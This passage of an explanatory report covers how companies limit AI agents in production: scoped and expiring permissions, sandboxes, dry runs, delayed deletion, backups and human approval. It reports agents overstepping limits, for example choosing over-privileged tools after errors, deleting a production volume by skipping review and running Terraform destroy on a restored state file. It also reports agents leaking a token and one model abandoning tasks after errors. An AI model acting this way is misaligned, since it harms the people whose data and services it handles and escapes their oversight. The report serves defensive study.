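The agent gets the third grant only after it has named the index and shown in staging that the query uses it. It cannot delete a production table or touch the finance job at any point. The durations are illustrative, but Parkinson and colleagues propose setting them by dividing a constant by a weight for the operation's power. With a constant of 60 minutes and weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, an agent could hold read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrator access for less than seven minutes.

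The third grant is harder to create than it appears in the table. PostgreSQL, a common database, lets only a table's owner create indexes on it, and the owner can also delete the table. No ordinary permission allows index creation alone, so the retailer would need a proxy or a deployment script that accepts the name of the index and runs one fixed command. By default, building an index blocks new orders until the build finishes, so the command should use the option that avoids this.

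Even well-chosen grants leave some risk. A diagnostic query can slow the database for customers even though it only reads data, so the first grant needs a time limit on each query. The new index takes up disk space, and a full disk originally broke the login service. The grants may also be the wrong ones. If the real cause is a badly written query in the application, the agent needs access to the code and has to stop and ask for it.

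### Predicting what each task needs

Preparing three grants by hand is reasonable for one repair but not for hundreds of tasks a day. Noyan tested whether software could choose the permissions from the description of the task. His design grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit for each department. In the second, a classifier reads the task and estimates which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules based on company policy that remove one of two permissions when having both would be dangerous, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites.

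The classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters that estimates the probability that a task needs each permission. The system grants the riskiest permissions only if that probability is at least 0.8. The threshold is 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the least risky. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100. The tasks come from six departments of a fictional company, and each has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs.

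The evaluation weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, giving an agent with all 15 permissions an exposure of 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding the classifier removed 78.3% of what remained, bringing the total reduction to 84.4%.

These percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The evaluation's separate figure for unnecessary access is a better guide to the excess. After scoping, tasks kept permissions worth 4.85 points on average, of which only about 0.53 were unnecessary. By that measure, scoping removed roughly 98% of the excess access.

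However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and keep precision, the share of granted permissions that are correct, at 0.90 or above. No setting he tried met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, removed a needed permission from only 11% of tasks, but it left almost twice as much excess access as the small classifier at the same settings.

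The classifier caused most of that disruption. The department limits achieved the first 28% of the reduction and conflicted with only 5 of the 600 tasks. A company could reasonably apply such limits now and run the classifier in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, which Noyan's design allows.

The rules against dangerous pairs of permissions made no measurable difference, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to every permission a department may hold, the rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of their tasks. Almost none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions. He concludes that such rules should act only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but he has not tested that version.

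The study compares predicted permissions with labels, and no agent carried out the tasks. The training and test tasks also come from the same fictional company, and they state fairly clearly what the work involves, whereas operations requests often don't. For example, "Customers cannot log in, please fix it" doesn't mention disks, session tables or restarts. A classifier given only that sentence would lack the same local knowledge that the agent lacks, so it would have to grant too much access or stop the repair. Issuing access in stages, as with the slow query, avoids the need to predict the whole task at the start.

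### When the agent has a more powerful tool to hand

Unnecessarily wide permissions are risky partly because agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that works. In their proposal, Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. Each model was given a task and six simulated tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than the task required. In one scenario, the task is to record an employee's new manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system with its usual checks, and a more powerful one writes directly to the database.

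The 30% figure includes every case in which a model used a powerful tool within five turns while at least one standard tool remained untried. The experimenters made the standard tools fail at first with temporary errors, so the figure also covers models that began correctly and escalated after an error. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Overall rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. DeepSeek-v3.2 escalated in 46.4% of infrastructure tasks, well above its average. The test did not include the newest models.

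*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a rerun of an earlier study, suggests that tool failures cause most over-privileged tool selection, at least in small models. Two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when everything worked, but escalated too early in 56.6% and 63.4% when the standard tools failed at first. The rerun did not reproduce the original result for Llama-3.1-8B, which escalated in 55.9% of cases in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, possibly because the two studies ran the models differently.

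The rerun also shows that the original measure misses many uses of powerful tools. It does not count cases where a model tries each of the three standard tools once and then uses a powerful one, even though every standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. By the original measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. The model could not have known that a retry would succeed, but the errors described temporary faults, and an engineer would probably have tried again before writing directly to a live database.

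One possible remedy is to show agents how much power each tool carries. In the elastic proposal, each minute of extra access uses up part of the agent's limited budget. The rate is the sum of the weights of the permissions the agent holds, multiplied by a factor that rises as it approaches a forbidden combination. If the combination has three parts, the factor is 1.5 when the agent holds one and 3 when it holds two, and the system refuses the third. In the proposal's example, reading a repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because write access adds a second part. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240. The example is a simulation, with parameters chosen to show how the scheme works.

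The rerun tested a weaker version, in which each tool's description included a power rating from 1 to 10 but nothing enforced a budget. The ratings cut early escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models still escalated after trying the remaining standard tools. Adding an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry failed ones worked better. With both the ratings and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but still used one in 39.3%.

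An agent cannot escalate to a tool it doesn't have, so leaving out a tool is more dependable than labelling it. Yang and colleagues reduced escalation by training models specifically against it, from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, but a company that rents a model usually can't retrain it that way.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Checking permissions one at a time can miss what they make possible together. Suppose one of the retailer's agents summarises incidents in a shared queue, and another reads the queue and is allowed to delete old data. The first agent has no access to the database. But if it mistakenly writes that the "sessions_old" table is no longer in use, the second might delete it, even though each agent's permissions looked safe when reviewed separately.

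Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a formal check for such chains. It starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below. The distance between two actions on different resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between a finance action and an engineering action is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two resources that share only the company as a whole are 0.875 apart.

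The next step is to find out which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared resource, the strength of the link is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. Links weaker than a threshold set by the company are ignored. An agent's effective autonomy is then its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through the remaining links.

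A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans a greater distance than the company's limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No link joins areas that policy keeps apart, or connects an agent that approves access with the agent that receives it.

The last condition catches a problem that ordinary reviews easily miss. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests the release of a resource and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the release. Each agent is within its own limit, but the requester can influence the decision on its request.

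An ordinary computer can easily handle the calculation, which requires at most about 3.9 million comparisons for fifty agents with 40 permissions each. Preparing the inputs is harder. Somebody has to list every resource and its sensitivity, every action, which approvals unlock which access, which agents can communicate, and which areas must stay separate, and then choose both limits. The company must repeat the check whenever permissions or resources change. At the retailer, the list would probably omit the mobile app's use of "sessions_old".

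Parisel gives an invented example and doesn't test the check on a real company, so nobody knows how many of the alarms would be worth investigating. The model also leaves out timing. Its most important limitation for accidents like those at PocketOS is that it counts reading a database and deleting it as zero distance apart, because both actions concern the same resource. The check can therefore supplement limits on individual operations but can't replace them. A company with only a few agents could first list what each one writes, who reads it and what those readers are allowed to do, starting with agents that give any kind of approval.

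### What narrow access costs

The setup takes skilled work before any agent does anything useful. The retailer would have to create the identities, run the proxy, and write scripts for building indexes and for every other common repair. Noyan's classifier took about 14 minutes to train, but only because 600 labelled tasks and a written policy already existed. He also found that some permissions were too coarse for any classifier to handle well. A third of the remaining excess, weighted by risk, came from the single permission to read databases, which covered both harmless and confidential data.

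Limited credentials will keep stalling some tasks. At the rate in Noyan's test, if a company gave agents 200 tasks a day, about 46 would lack a needed permission. Some agents also stop when they could safely continue. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and gave up. Instructing it to retry at the same level of privilege raised completion to 32.0%. During an outage, stalls make customers wait longer. The elastic scheme could make this worse, because repeated requests raise the price and an empty budget withdraws all extra access, possibly in the middle of a repair.

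When an agent's tasks keep getting blocked, the obvious fix for engineers is to give it more access. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that people overwhelmed by permission prompts often grant too much. They examined five commercial agents and found that most relied on frequent prompts, on automatic review that users could barely see or control, or on both. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, none fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

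Such widening is easy to overlook because each step seems sensible. An engineer who adds a permission to end an outage has probably made the right decision, but the agent may still hold that permission a year later. Under the elastic proposal, such additions expire by default. If an agent needs the same permission in a large share of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. It also suggests removing unused permissions. Parkinson and colleagues caution that frequent use shows only that the work requires a permission, and the owner still has to judge whether the agent can safely hold it all the time.

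## What do sandboxes, dry runs and backups protect against?

An agent can still make mistakes with the permissions its task requires. At the retailer with the failing login service, whoever has to delete old session records to free the disk can also delete the wrong ones. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, so a mistake made there doesn't affect live systems. A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it, so a person or a program can stop a bad command. Backups and delayed deletion let the company reverse a mistake afterward.

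### How a sandbox contains an agent

An agent acts by running programs, and a sandbox restricts what those programs can do. It typically gives them access to one project folder and hides the rest of the disk. It also prevents them from seeing or stopping programs outside the sandbox and limits their memory and processor time. Their network traffic goes through a gateway that forwards requests to approved addresses, such as a site for downloading software packages, and blocks everything else. If an agent in such a sandbox deleted every file it found, the company would lose one copy of one project.

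The restrictions have to come from outside the agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted computer user, whose every request to open a file or send data goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They point out that safety instructions in an agent's files can't replace such restrictions, because later text can override them. In all four agents they examined, which people run on their own machines, the software that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text. They were concerned with attackers, but a well-meaning agent can also bypass a weak check. For example, a rule inside the agent's file-reading tool has no effect when the agent opens the same file from the command line.

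Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the host computer's kernel limits to a private set of files, processes and network connections. All containers on a machine share that kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program escape from any of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. To escape, a program would usually need a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers far fewer openings than a shared kernel. Containers start faster and use less memory, so companies often prefer them for short tasks.

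For honest mistakes, the choice between a container and a virtual machine matters less than what the company puts inside. A confused agent is unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw, but it can easily empty a folder that an engineer has shared from the host. Neither kind of sandbox would have saved PocketOS if it had contained the token and an open route to Railway, because the agent deleted the volume with an ordinary web request.

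### Why the isolation leaks

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because engineers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Operations work nearly always needs one or the other. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, a summary of Google's approach, that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions. At the retailer, an agent in a sealed sandbox could not find out that the disk was full.

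Engineers therefore open holes in the sandbox, usually for good reasons. The agent needs the live logs, then a software package, then the payment provider's API to see why orders are failing. A hole that only lets data in does the least harm. The retailer could copy logs and measurements into the sandbox every minute and let the agent diagnose the fault from the copy. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google's AI Alert agents can read production but not change it. When an alarm goes off, they spend about two minutes collecting logs, measurements and recent changes.

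The risk of letting a sandboxed agent send outgoing requests is harder to judge, because the address that answers a diagnostic query may also accept a request to delete data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that even specialists get this wrong, as weaknesses in test environments at AI laboratories let agents reach outside systems in 2026.

A staging environment is a looser kind of sandbox, and many are not fully separate from production. If the two share a storage volume, deleting the staging data deletes the live data. If they share a token, the only safeguard is naming the right target in each command. That is how a staging task at PocketOS could affect production, even though Railway offers separate environments. Sharing a cloud account causes subtler problems. For instance, a load test in staging can use up the account's server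 quota just when production needs more servers.

One way to test the separation between staging and production is to list everything the staging credentials can delete. The list should not include production or its backups.

People often start sharing infrastructure to save a little money. Alexey Grigorev, the developer who lost 2.5 years of course records in February 2026, wanted to host a second website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) recalls that Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He put both under one configuration anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

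### What a dry run shows

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". Its dry run, called a plan, compares the description with the state file and lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete.

He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and planned to build them all again. He had let the agent run both the plan and the command that carries it out, so he noticed the long list of servers to be created only when Terraform was already creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete just the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it over the current one without his noticing. When the agent could not finish the cleanup piece by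 piece, it ran the command that destroys everything listed in the state file, which by then described the course platform.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but Terraform destroyed production because the file had been restored. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the wait. The list would have worked as a dry run because it would have included the production database, but the process did not require anyone to read it.

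A dry run can also miss important effects, because it reports only what would happen on the system it runs on. A dry run of deleting the "sessions_old" table would show how many rows would be deleted and how much disk space would be freed, but not that the mobile app still writes to that table. A dry run of restarting the login service would list some processes, but not the warehouse scanners that depend on the service.

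The result of a check can also go out of date within minutes, so the check needs to run immediately before the action. For example, returning a program to its previous version is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new configuration (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*).

A dry run has to cover every route to the system. Railway's dashboard collects changes and shows them for review before applying them. Abdelwahab concedes that the agent at PocketOS skipped this review by calling the API directly.

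### Google's checks between the agent and production

Google builds the protection into the tools that change production, so that no caller can skip it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that any system agents use must offer a dry-run mode, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can all predict an action's blast radius. Every agent must have rate limits, and people must be able to interrupt anything it does. The tools must be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

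One example is draining a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of service by removing its entry from the load balancer, the system that spreads customers' requests across servers. Engineers do this when a cell malfunctions. At Google, an agent cannot run a script to drain a cell. It has to send a request to Actus, a control plane (a central service that handles changes to production). Actus checks whether the remaining cells have enough capacity and applies a global rate limit. It treats requests from people the same way.

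The capacity check has to happen at the moment of the action because traffic changes. Suppose a service has five cells that can each handle 100,000 requests a second. At night customers send 320,000, so draining one cell is safe, since the other four can handle 400,000. At the evening peak of 430,000, the same action overloads the other four. Suppose also that two agents each decide to drain a different cell on the same night. Each agent's calculation is correct, but together they leave capacity for only 300,000 requests a second, which is too little, and customers are affected. Actus also checks for concurrent actions, which neither agent could reliably do alone.

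A request goes through several steps:

1. The agent chooses from a list of approved tools and submits what it wants to do. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
2. Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk is high or production is behaving strangely, it holds the action and asks an engineer, even if the agent normally has permission to act alone.
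3. After the action, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded. Engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress or blocks new ones.

Requiring an open incident is a good defence against overeager actions, since an agent that started draining cells outside its task would have no incident to cite. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe similar checks on Google's command-line assistant. Each tool has a label for its possible impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive, and a policy layer can refuse a valid command because of current conditions. One sample policy forbids global restarts during peak traffic. The retailer could enforce its Friday rule in the same way, even if the agent ignored its instructions, but somebody would still have to think of the rule first.

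A rate limit caps how often an action may happen. In an example from Cloudflare, an automated task may run no more than once an hour and three times a day. A task that keeps triggering suggests a wider problem that may need a person's attention. A circuit breaker stops an action altogether when something goes wrong. Slides from a 2018 USENIX conference describe an earlier constraint service with "automatic braking", which stopped approving upgrades to network switches if recent upgrades had broken some of them.

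These limits work best against repeated mistakes. If fifty copies of an agent share a wrong idea about a server, a global limit of one restart an hour gives engineers time to notice the mistake after the first restart. A limit that applies to each agent separately would allow fifty restarts at once. Neither limit would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took a single request.

A central gate can itself fail. The 2018 slides recommend regression tests and a big red button in case the safety service's own configuration is wrong. An agent that finds another credential can bypass the gate, so Google also bans standing access for agents. The design is well reasoned, and the white paper reports that Google's incident-handling agent has run on thousands of incidents. But it gives no count of the harmful actions that Actus stopped or the useful ones it delayed, so outsiders can't yet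 tell how well the design works.

### Making deletion wait

Unlike most dangerous actions, deletion can be made reversible by delaying it. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains how the dashboard did this. When a user deleted a volume, the system scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators. If somebody cancelled, the system restored the volume. Otherwise it destroyed the data at the scheduled time. The published code still allowed immediate deletion when a request did not ask for a delay.

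After the loss at PocketOS, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. In August, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described deletion as permanent, so a customer who relied on it might not have looked for the undo option in time. Other providers still delete volumes immediately. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the action "cannot be undone".

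A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour waiting period ends on Sunday evening, before most of the staff return.

The delay may also fail to cover similar actions. On 7 May, in *Production Data Loss*, Railway customer muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply explained that deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period but wiping its contents does not. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect a table that an agent deletes inside the database, because the volume itself stays in place.

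The retailer could add its own delay by renaming "sessions_old" and deleting it a week later. The mobile app would start reporting errors at once, and an engineer could fix them by changing the name back. But the renamed table would still fill half the disk, which was the reason for deleting it. To free the space sooner, the agent would have to copy the table to other storage before deleting it. Restoring that copy would take longer than changing a name, and customers could not log in until it was done.

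### Backups that survive the mistake

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the same mistake cannot destroy the backup. An early 2026 version of Railway's documentation already included the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Snapshots, which are copies of a database at one moment, can also disappear with the database, as Grigorev's did. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps copies in a separate vault, from which a customer can restore a deleted volume.

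Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends using three kinds of copy together:

| Copy | How far back it reaches | Where it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | Daily copies for 6 days, weekly for a month, monthly for three months | The same project and environment |
| Point-in-time recovery | Any moment in roughly the last four weeks | A new database beside the original |
| Exported dump | Whenever somebody made one | Anywhere |

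Point-in-time recovery keeps a full copy of the database and a continuous log of later changes. The system loads the copy into a separate database and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as a minute before the agent deleted a table. The original keeps running, and an engineer can copy back only the missing data. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would lose today's orders.

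According to the guide, only dumps stored offsite survive the deletion of a project or volume. Railway did recover PocketOS's data from its own "disaster backups", but customers cannot start that kind of recovery themselves, and PocketOS waited days for it, so a company should plan as if those copies did not exist. The guide's example stores the dumps inside the same project, but a separate account that the agent cannot reach would be safer.

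Companies also need to test their backups. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway support thread, describes a user who accidentally deleted a development volume, re-attached it and still could not get the data back. The guide calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified". It suggests restoring a dump into a scratch database, comparing each table's row count with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. If the retailer's last dump is 15 hours old when data is deleted and restoring it takes three hours, the retailer loses 15 hours of orders and is down for at least three hours.

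Grigorev automated his backup test after the accident. At about three every morning, a program builds a new database from the night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. It then stops the new copy, keeps it ready for emergencies and deletes the previous day's. The query shows that the database opens, but not that it contains the latest records. Because the program needs permission to delete databases, it should be able to delete only the copies it made. Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, which must be switched off before anyone can delete the database. An agent with enough access could switch it off, but only as a separate, deliberate step.

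Some database services also offer branches, writable copies that take seconds to create because they share unchanged data with the original. An agent can test a risky change on a branch instead of in production, and the engineer can discard the branch if the change fails. The test is also more realistic than one in a half-empty staging database. But a branch contains real customer records, so the agent's sandbox has to stop them from leaking. A branch may also depend on the same storage as the original, in which case it can't replace a backup.

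Undoing a change to software can be harder than restoring a file. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when agents release dozens of changes quickly, returning to the last good version may also remove security fixes made since then. They recommend switches that turn off one faulty feature without affecting the rest.

### What cannot be undone

Backups can't undo a leak. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to share a script through an outside website where others might have read it. An engineer can make copies of a token useless by canceling it, but copies of a customer list stay usable. Confidential data therefore has to be protected before the agent acts, mainly by a sandbox that keeps the data out or blocks the route to the outside.

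Payments and messages are slightly easier to handle because a company can hold them in a queue for a few minutes or hours. This gives people time to cancel them, much as Railway's delay does for deletions. Once they have gone out, a refund returns the money but not the goods that a warehouse has already shipped, and an apology doesn't unsend an email. The queue also delays every legitimate payment and message.

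Recovering data does not undo the harm caused by downtime. Grigorev got his data back, but his platform was offline for about a day, and the support plan he bought that night adds roughly 10% to his Amazon bill. If the platform had been a shop, customers who could not log in might have bought elsewhere.

A test can also have effects outside the test environment. If the retailer's staging environment uses the live email account, an agent rehearsing the order process there could email thousands of customers to say that their parcels are on the way, and restoring the staging database would not recall those emails.

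## How much does human approval catch?

Somebody has to catch an irreversible mistake before it happens, and many companies give that job to a person. At the retailer with the failing login service, an engineer could check the agent's work in four ways:

| Kind of check | What the engineer sees | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command, just before it runs | Its effects on the rest of the system |
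| Approving a plan | A summary such as "delete old sessions, then restart the login service" | Steps the agent changes or adds later |
| Reviewing finished work | The changed code or settings | Damage the agent did along the way |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | The agent's commands as they run | Anything that finishes before she can react |

Reviewing finished work protects production only if the agent's output is a proposal, such as a code change that somebody still has to release. Watching the agent as it works helps when it goes wrong gradually, but would hardly have helped with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

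Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The types of action included destructive commands and changes to production settings. The answers are self-reported, and quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command. But only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, so most would have had trouble finding out afterwards whether a quick approval had been a mistake.

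Reviewers miss problems partly because approval prompts show them too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products consist of a raw command on a single line, which tells the reviewer less than a plan or a preview of changed files would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run the Python script setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

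### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people review individual actions. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

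The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Such a decline in attention among people who have to approve many mostly harmless actions is called approval fatigue.

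Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If a company eliminated reviewer fatigue, say with frequent breaks, but changed nothing else, human approval would still be a weak check.

By a rough estimate from these figures, adding human approval to auto mode would have helped only slightly. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused just 6 of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11%.

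### Paid testers and engineers on call

With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to engineers guarding their own systems.

The testers had no customers to lose and no knowledge of the project. They also knew the environment was artificial, so some may have noticed the dangerous command and approved it anyway. The test counts those approvals as misses.

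Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the command would appear. If testers who clicked quickly had usually answered more prompts by then, part of the fall would reflect their habits rather than fatigue. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions stopped, for either side of the test.

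Finally, Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its plans. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which makes the result more credible, but nobody has independently repeated the test.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison is limited because a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

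*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people were far more alert. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

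The two results differ partly because the tasks did. Yan described each action in plain language, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a whole session. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was also fairly harmless. For example, most participants allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. So people can catch far more than 13.6% under favourable conditions, but they still let about 40% through.

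A study of engineers guarding their own production system could measure the effect of local knowledge, which both experiments left out. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so recognising one took attention and general skill. Restarting the retailer's login service on a Friday looks ordinary. An automated check would probably allow it, but an engineer who remembers the warehouse scanners would not, so engineers might compare much better with the automated check on mistakes like this. They might also do worse than the testers on obvious mistakes, because dangerous commands are probably much rarer in real work than one per session.

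The retailer could run such a study itself by occasionally changing the text of a prompt, as Anthropic's vendor did. Some of the planted commands would be dangerous anywhere and others only at the retailer. Over several months, the retailer would count how many of each kind its on-call engineers refused and how often they refused harmless commands.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer to each was known.

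Users' settings reveal more than the approval rate does, because they show that many users have stopped using approval as a check for at least some of their work. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read the plans, perhaps because plans are written in ordinary language and arrive before the agent starts work. But a user may reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem. Anthropic has not published a test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, so it's unclear how well plan approval catches dangerous steps.

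Approving a plan and approving an action can also catch different mistakes. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, so reviewing it is a good way to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, this was developers' most common reason for stepping in (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. But the agent at PocketOS had a routine staging task, and a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume. A company that relies on plan approval therefore has to make the agent stop and ask again when it departs from the plan.

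### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops).

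Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users direct their attention better, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Growing complacency could also explain these figures. After months without an accident, people may stop checking but still interrupt an agent that is slow or has obviously misunderstood them. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists.

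Part of the increase in interruptions may have causes other than closer attention. A user who approves each action can refuse the next one at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product started everyone on manual approval, so newcomers had little chance to work any other way. The two averages may also describe different people, since the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt often.

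The survey by Wu and colleagues gives the complacency reading some support. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Even among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The researchers caution that these are correlations, and that developers may be shifting their attention from approval prompts to watching the agent.

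Neither study measured whether experienced users catch more dangerous actions than new ones, which is what would decide between the two readings.

### Why attention declines

Psychologists have studied this problem in pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners, and several of the causes they identified also apply to approval prompts.

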